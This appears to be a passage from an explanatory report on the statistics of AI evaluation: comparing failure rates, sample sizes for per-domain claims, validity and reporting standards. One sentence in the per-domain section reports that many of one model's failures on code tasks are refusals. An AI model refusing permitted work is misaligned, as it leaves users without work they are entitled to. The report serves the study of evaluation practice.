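A tester can claim that a system failed x% of the time on one test without showing that the test items represent anything else. But readers need to know what the test was and how to repeat it. Oumi's result for Google's AI Overviews comes close to this standard, because the published account gives the product, the month, the test and the number of searches.

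Most published results omit settings that another tester would need to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of the records lacked at least one such setting. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside tester had published results. The developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outside testers' records contained about 17% of them. The true figures may be somewhat better, because automated collection can miss settings that appear only in the text of a long document.

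A test's name can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues trace GPT-5's reported score of 99.4% "on MATH" to one part of MATH-500, a smaller version of that benchmark.

Two systems need to be tested under the same conditions to be compared. In 94 of 181 cases where several organizations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be noise, since the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. Still, scores from different developers' reports are a poor basis for claiming that one model is better than another.

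*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. The guide bases this on the overlap between the two models' intervals, which is too strict a test. With 830 and 870 correct answers out of 1,000, the intervals still overlap slightly, but two equally accurate models would differ by that much only about 1% of the time, even if their errors were independent.

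When both models answer the same questions, a *paired comparison* is more sensitive. The tester counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't help to separate them. With scores of 83 and 87 out of 100, the most lopsided split possible is 4 to 0. Two equally good models would produce a split like that 12.5% of the time, so the guide's conclusion is right for 100 questions. But if the models differ on 100 of 1,000 questions, scores of 830 and 870 imply a split of 70 to 30, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Readers can't do this calculation from two averages, which is one reason to publish the result for every question.

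The paired comparison as described applies to questions like those in the test. NIST points out that a difference can be significant for the exact questions in a benchmark but not for the larger population of similar questions. The tester therefore has to specify which of the two the claim is about.

### Claims about every tested domain

"Fails less across domains" could mean less on average or less in each domain. A model can fail less on average but more in some domains, so the second claim requires a clear difference in every domain. The comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Grok 4.6 meets this standard on GLOBEBENCH, the test in which models predict how an environment will respond to an agent's action. Astra's failure rate is 17 to 31 percentage points lower than Grok's in each of the five domains. Every gap is more than four standard errors, and would still be more than two if similar items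 increased the variance fourfold.

The measured failure rates do not support a claim that either Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.5 fails less often across domains. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate is 26 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's in games but 16 points higher in code, where many of Claude Fable 5.1's failures are refusals.

Showing that a failure rate is below some limit in every domain can take a very large test. Suppose a tester wants to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time in each of six domains, with 95% confidence that all six statements are true. By the Bonferroni correction, the chance of wrongly passing any one domain must be at most 5%/6, or 0.83%. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.83% when n is 477. Each domain therefore needs 477 items without a failure, for a total of 2,862.

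If the tester will make the claim only when all six domains pass, 299 items per domain are enough. The claim would be false only if at least one domain had a failure rate of 1% or more, and that domain would have at most a 5% chance of passing. With 477 items per domain, the tester can still make the claim for four domains if the other two fail.

Even a very good system will usually fail a test that allows no failures in any of six domains. If its true failure rate is 0.1% in every domain, a tenth of the limit, it has a 62% chance of completing 477 items in one domain without a failure but only a 6% chance of doing so in all six. A more practical plan is to use about 1,030 items per domain and allow up to three failures in each. The same system would then pass in all six about 88% of the time. These numbers are for independent items. With the design effect of 2.8 from the earlier tax example,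 the zero-failure test would need about 1,340 items per domain instead of 477.

A higher limit on the failure rate is easier to establish. On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had measured failure rates between 29.0% and 33.0% in four domains. After allowing for similarity between claims in the same conversation, the data support a limit of 40% in all four, provided that the rate counts failed responses in programming and failed statements in the other domains. They don't support a limit of 35%, because the uncertainty range for law extends to about 38%.

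### Claims about new domains and about AI in general

The strength of a claim about new domains depends on the number of domains tested. Suppose a tester draws six domains at random from one kind of work, measures each failure rate perfectly and finds that all six are below 1%. At 95% confidence, up to 39% of the other domains could still have higher rates, because six random draws would all miss such domains about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that at least 95% of domains have rates below 1%, the tester would need a sample of 59 domains, all with rates below 1%.

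Testers rarely choose domains at random, and few have tested close to 59. Zhou and colleagues came closer than most to testing such a claim, since they predicted success rates on benchmarks held out of the training data. Their average calibration error of 3.7 points supports a claim about the new benchmarks as a group, but not about each one.

A NIST program that began in July 2026 could eventually provide better evidence. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, it tests models in several domains with the same metrics, on data that developers can't use for training. The first tests cover models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside organizations can contribute datasets, so which domains it covers will depend on who volunteers.

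It is much harder to say how often AI systems in general fail. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports Scale AI's claim that models are "generally 50% accurate" on chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The company had tested about 30 models on 600 questions, and the best were about 67% accurate. The claim reasonably describes those models on that test. But the average would change if Scale AI had chosen other models, and it doesn't describe any product that a chemist might use.

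A claim about an AI's failure rate has no clear meaning unless it is restricted to one kind of question. On GLOBEBENCH alone, the failure rate ranges from 43.6% to 99.5% depending on the model and domain. NIST writes in a draft on its measurement work that it doesn't believe a single meaningful metric could measure all of AI. A tester could still estimate the failure rate for a defined set of uses, such as a random sample of one product's requests in one month. The study of students' ChatGPT conversations did something similar on a small scale, but its 26 participants chose which conversations to submit, so the sample wasn't random.

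### When one failure costs more than another

A failure rate counts a misspelled name and a wrong tax filing equally. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 answers from each of two more invented models, J and K. A minor failure costs $20 in staff time, and a serious one costs $5,000.

| | Minor failures | Serious failures | Failure rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 120 | 1 | 12.1% | $7,400 |
| K | 55 | 5 | 6.0% | $26,100 |

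K fails half as often as J but costs more than three times as much. J is cheaper whenever a serious failure costs more than about 16 times as much as a minor one.

The test is large enough to show that K fails less often overall, but not that it fails seriously more often. If the two models were equally likely to fail seriously, six serious failures would still split 5 to 1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time. If the true rates of serious failure are 0.5% and 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

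No amount of money could make up for some failures, such as deleting a hospital's records, so the firm can set a separate limit on serious failures. To show that their rate is below 0.1% in each of six domains, it would need to test almost 4,800 items per domain without a serious failure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the average result, the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were.

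### Whether the test measures what the claim is about

A larger sample does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the ability or behavior it is meant to measure. *External validity* is the extent to which its results hold outside the test. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Ryan Burnell, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gave the example of a chatbot that scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam but may still fail on tasks that are common or important in legal work. The score is therefore not enough to decide whether lawyers should use it.

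Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found that many had weaknesses that no error bar would reveal:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that they measure it | 53.4% |
| Choose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
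| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The review covers papers up to 2024 and excludes tests that companies released without peer review, so current practice may differ. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

One of their examples shows how a good exam for people can mislead testers of AI. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Models have more trouble with large numbers, so a low failure rate on the AIME wouldn't predict how often they fail at calculations with them. A test can also measure more than one skill. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model can fail because of the format even when its answer is correct.

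A benchmark's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues consider the GSM8K problem set a generally valid test of school mathematics but want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

Testers can check validity by reading a sample of failures to see whether they are the kind the claim is about, and by comparing test results with outcomes in use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) recommends revising metrics repeatedly as evidence comes in, a lesson it takes from safety testing in fields such as aerospace and medicine. Automated grading may also lead evaluators to choose tasks that a machine can score over the ones they care about. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate and to compare automated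 grades with human ones on a representative sample.

### What evaluators should report and what they do report

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, April 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued for more detailed reporting because overall scores make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation. They cited a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They also cited an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer but missed some cancers that all six had found.

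They recommended four practices:

- break results down by features that might affect performance, and explain any averaging
- design benchmarks that vary those features systematically
- publish every system's result on every item
- publish information about each item, including its features

They also acknowledged that labeling items takes work and that dividing results into small groups produces differences that are only noise, so they advised choosing the important features in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons.

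Official guidance now covers how to report AI evaluations. ISED wants evaluators to state a test's purpose and methods, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026. According to Princeton University, the guide suggests qualifying claims and reporting results for individual items as well as averages. Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organizations design tests for their own uses.

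This guidance is voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but developers that sign it commit themselves to its requirements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that these include showing that model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. (*Internal validity* means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test.)

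Benchmark reporting falls far short of good practice. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organization.

Two sets of results from 2026 are reported better. GLOBEBENCH follows the advice to break results down: it gives each model's failure rate by domain and labels items by features such as how far an action's effects reach. But its intervals treat items from the same template as independent. Princeton University's agent tracker reports repeated runs, changes in wording, stated confidence and unsafe actions separately, which is more than Burnell and colleagues asked for. It shows less than GLOBEBENCH about domains, because its two benchmarks differ in other ways besides subject.

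Publishing everything also has risks. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks could help criminals, and developers may train models on any questions that become public. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material and keep part of every test private. They can still publish item-level results. A file that lists each item's number, domain, group and result, without its text, would let readers run paired comparisons, account for similar items and reweight the domains.

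### A report for models A and B

A report on models A and B should begin with what the tester counted: "Each model made one attempt at each of 800 items, 200 per domain, with the same scaffold and grader. A wrong final answer or a refusal counts as a failure." It should also name the model versions and settings, and give the grader's error rates in each domain. The results could then look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

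| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 10 of 200, 5% (2.7% to 9.0%) | 18 of 200, 9% (5.8% to 13.8%) |
| Medicine | 14 of 200, 7% (4.2% to 11.4%) | 22 of 200, 11% (7.4% to 16.1%) |
| Law | 18 of 200, 9% (5.8% to 13.8%) | 21 of 200, 10.5% (7.0% to 15.5%) |
| Tax | 38 of 200, 19% (14.2% to 25.0%) | 19 of 200, 9.5% (6.2% to 14.4%) |
| All items | 80 of 800, 10% (8.1% to 12.3%) | 80 of 800, 10% (8.1% to 12.3%) |
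| Between-domain spread | 5.9 points (2.8 to 23) | 0 points (0 to 2.7) |
| Worst domain | Tax, about 18% after partial pooling | Medicine, not clearly worse than the others |
| Upper limit that holds for all four domains | 26% | 17% |
| Prediction for a new domain | 1.2% to 45% | About 5% to 18% if the spread is 2.7 points |
| Repeated runs | Not measured | Not measured |

The upper limits are set so that all four hold together with 95% confidence, as a claim about every tested domain requires. They support the claim "fails less than 20% of the time in every tested domain" for B but not for A. B's predicted range uses the largest plausible spread because the estimated spread, zero, would make the range misleadingly narrow.

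Readers who want only a few sentences could get the following:

> Models A and B each failed on 10% of the items. A failed much more often in tax (19%) than in the other three domains together (7%). B's failure rates did not clearly differ between domains. B fails less often than A in tax, but the test is too small to show which model fails less in geography, medicine or law taken separately. The tester tried each item once, so the results do not show whether a second try would help.

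The difference in tax is 9.5 percentage points, or 2.7 standard errors, and remains significant after correcting for four comparisons (p ≈ 2.5%). A's 4-point advantage in geography is only 1.6 standard errors. Without the intervals, a reader would probably conclude that A is better at geography.

### When a single score is enough

Few people have time to read a table like this for every model. A single score lets them compare systems "at a glance", as Burnell and colleagues concede. It also requires fewer test items, because the tester doesn't need to measure every domain precisely. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organizations that lack time, expertise or resources.

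A single score can also be harder to manipulate than a detailed report. Suppose two models are equally good in 20 domains. Each still has about a 40% chance of looking significantly better than the other in at least one domain by chance, and a developer who sees the results first can choose to advertise only those domains. Agreeing in advance on one score, with fixed domains and weights, prevents this. But somebody other than the developer must choose the score, because a developer could pick the benchmark on which its model does best.

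Single scores often rank models correctly when the differences are large, but they are less reliable for similar models. A single score is therefore enough for a firm to make a shortlist, especially if the firm will test the shortlisted models on its own work. It can also be enough for a final choice if one model is far ahead, the test resembles the intended use and a wrong choice is easy to reverse. A developer can also use a single score to check whether a new version of a product does worse on a fixed test, although the average could stay stable while performance in one domain declines.

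It is not enough for predicting how many answers staff will have to correct or for deciding whether a system meets a safety limit, because both depend on the actual failure rate in a particular kind of work. It is also not enough if some failures are much more serious than others.

Evaluators can publish a single score along with the detailed results. Reuel and colleagues present the same records as both a plain-language summary for readers such as policymakers and a technical view for researchers. A buyer could start with the 10% score for models A and B, then check the domain results before using either model for tax.
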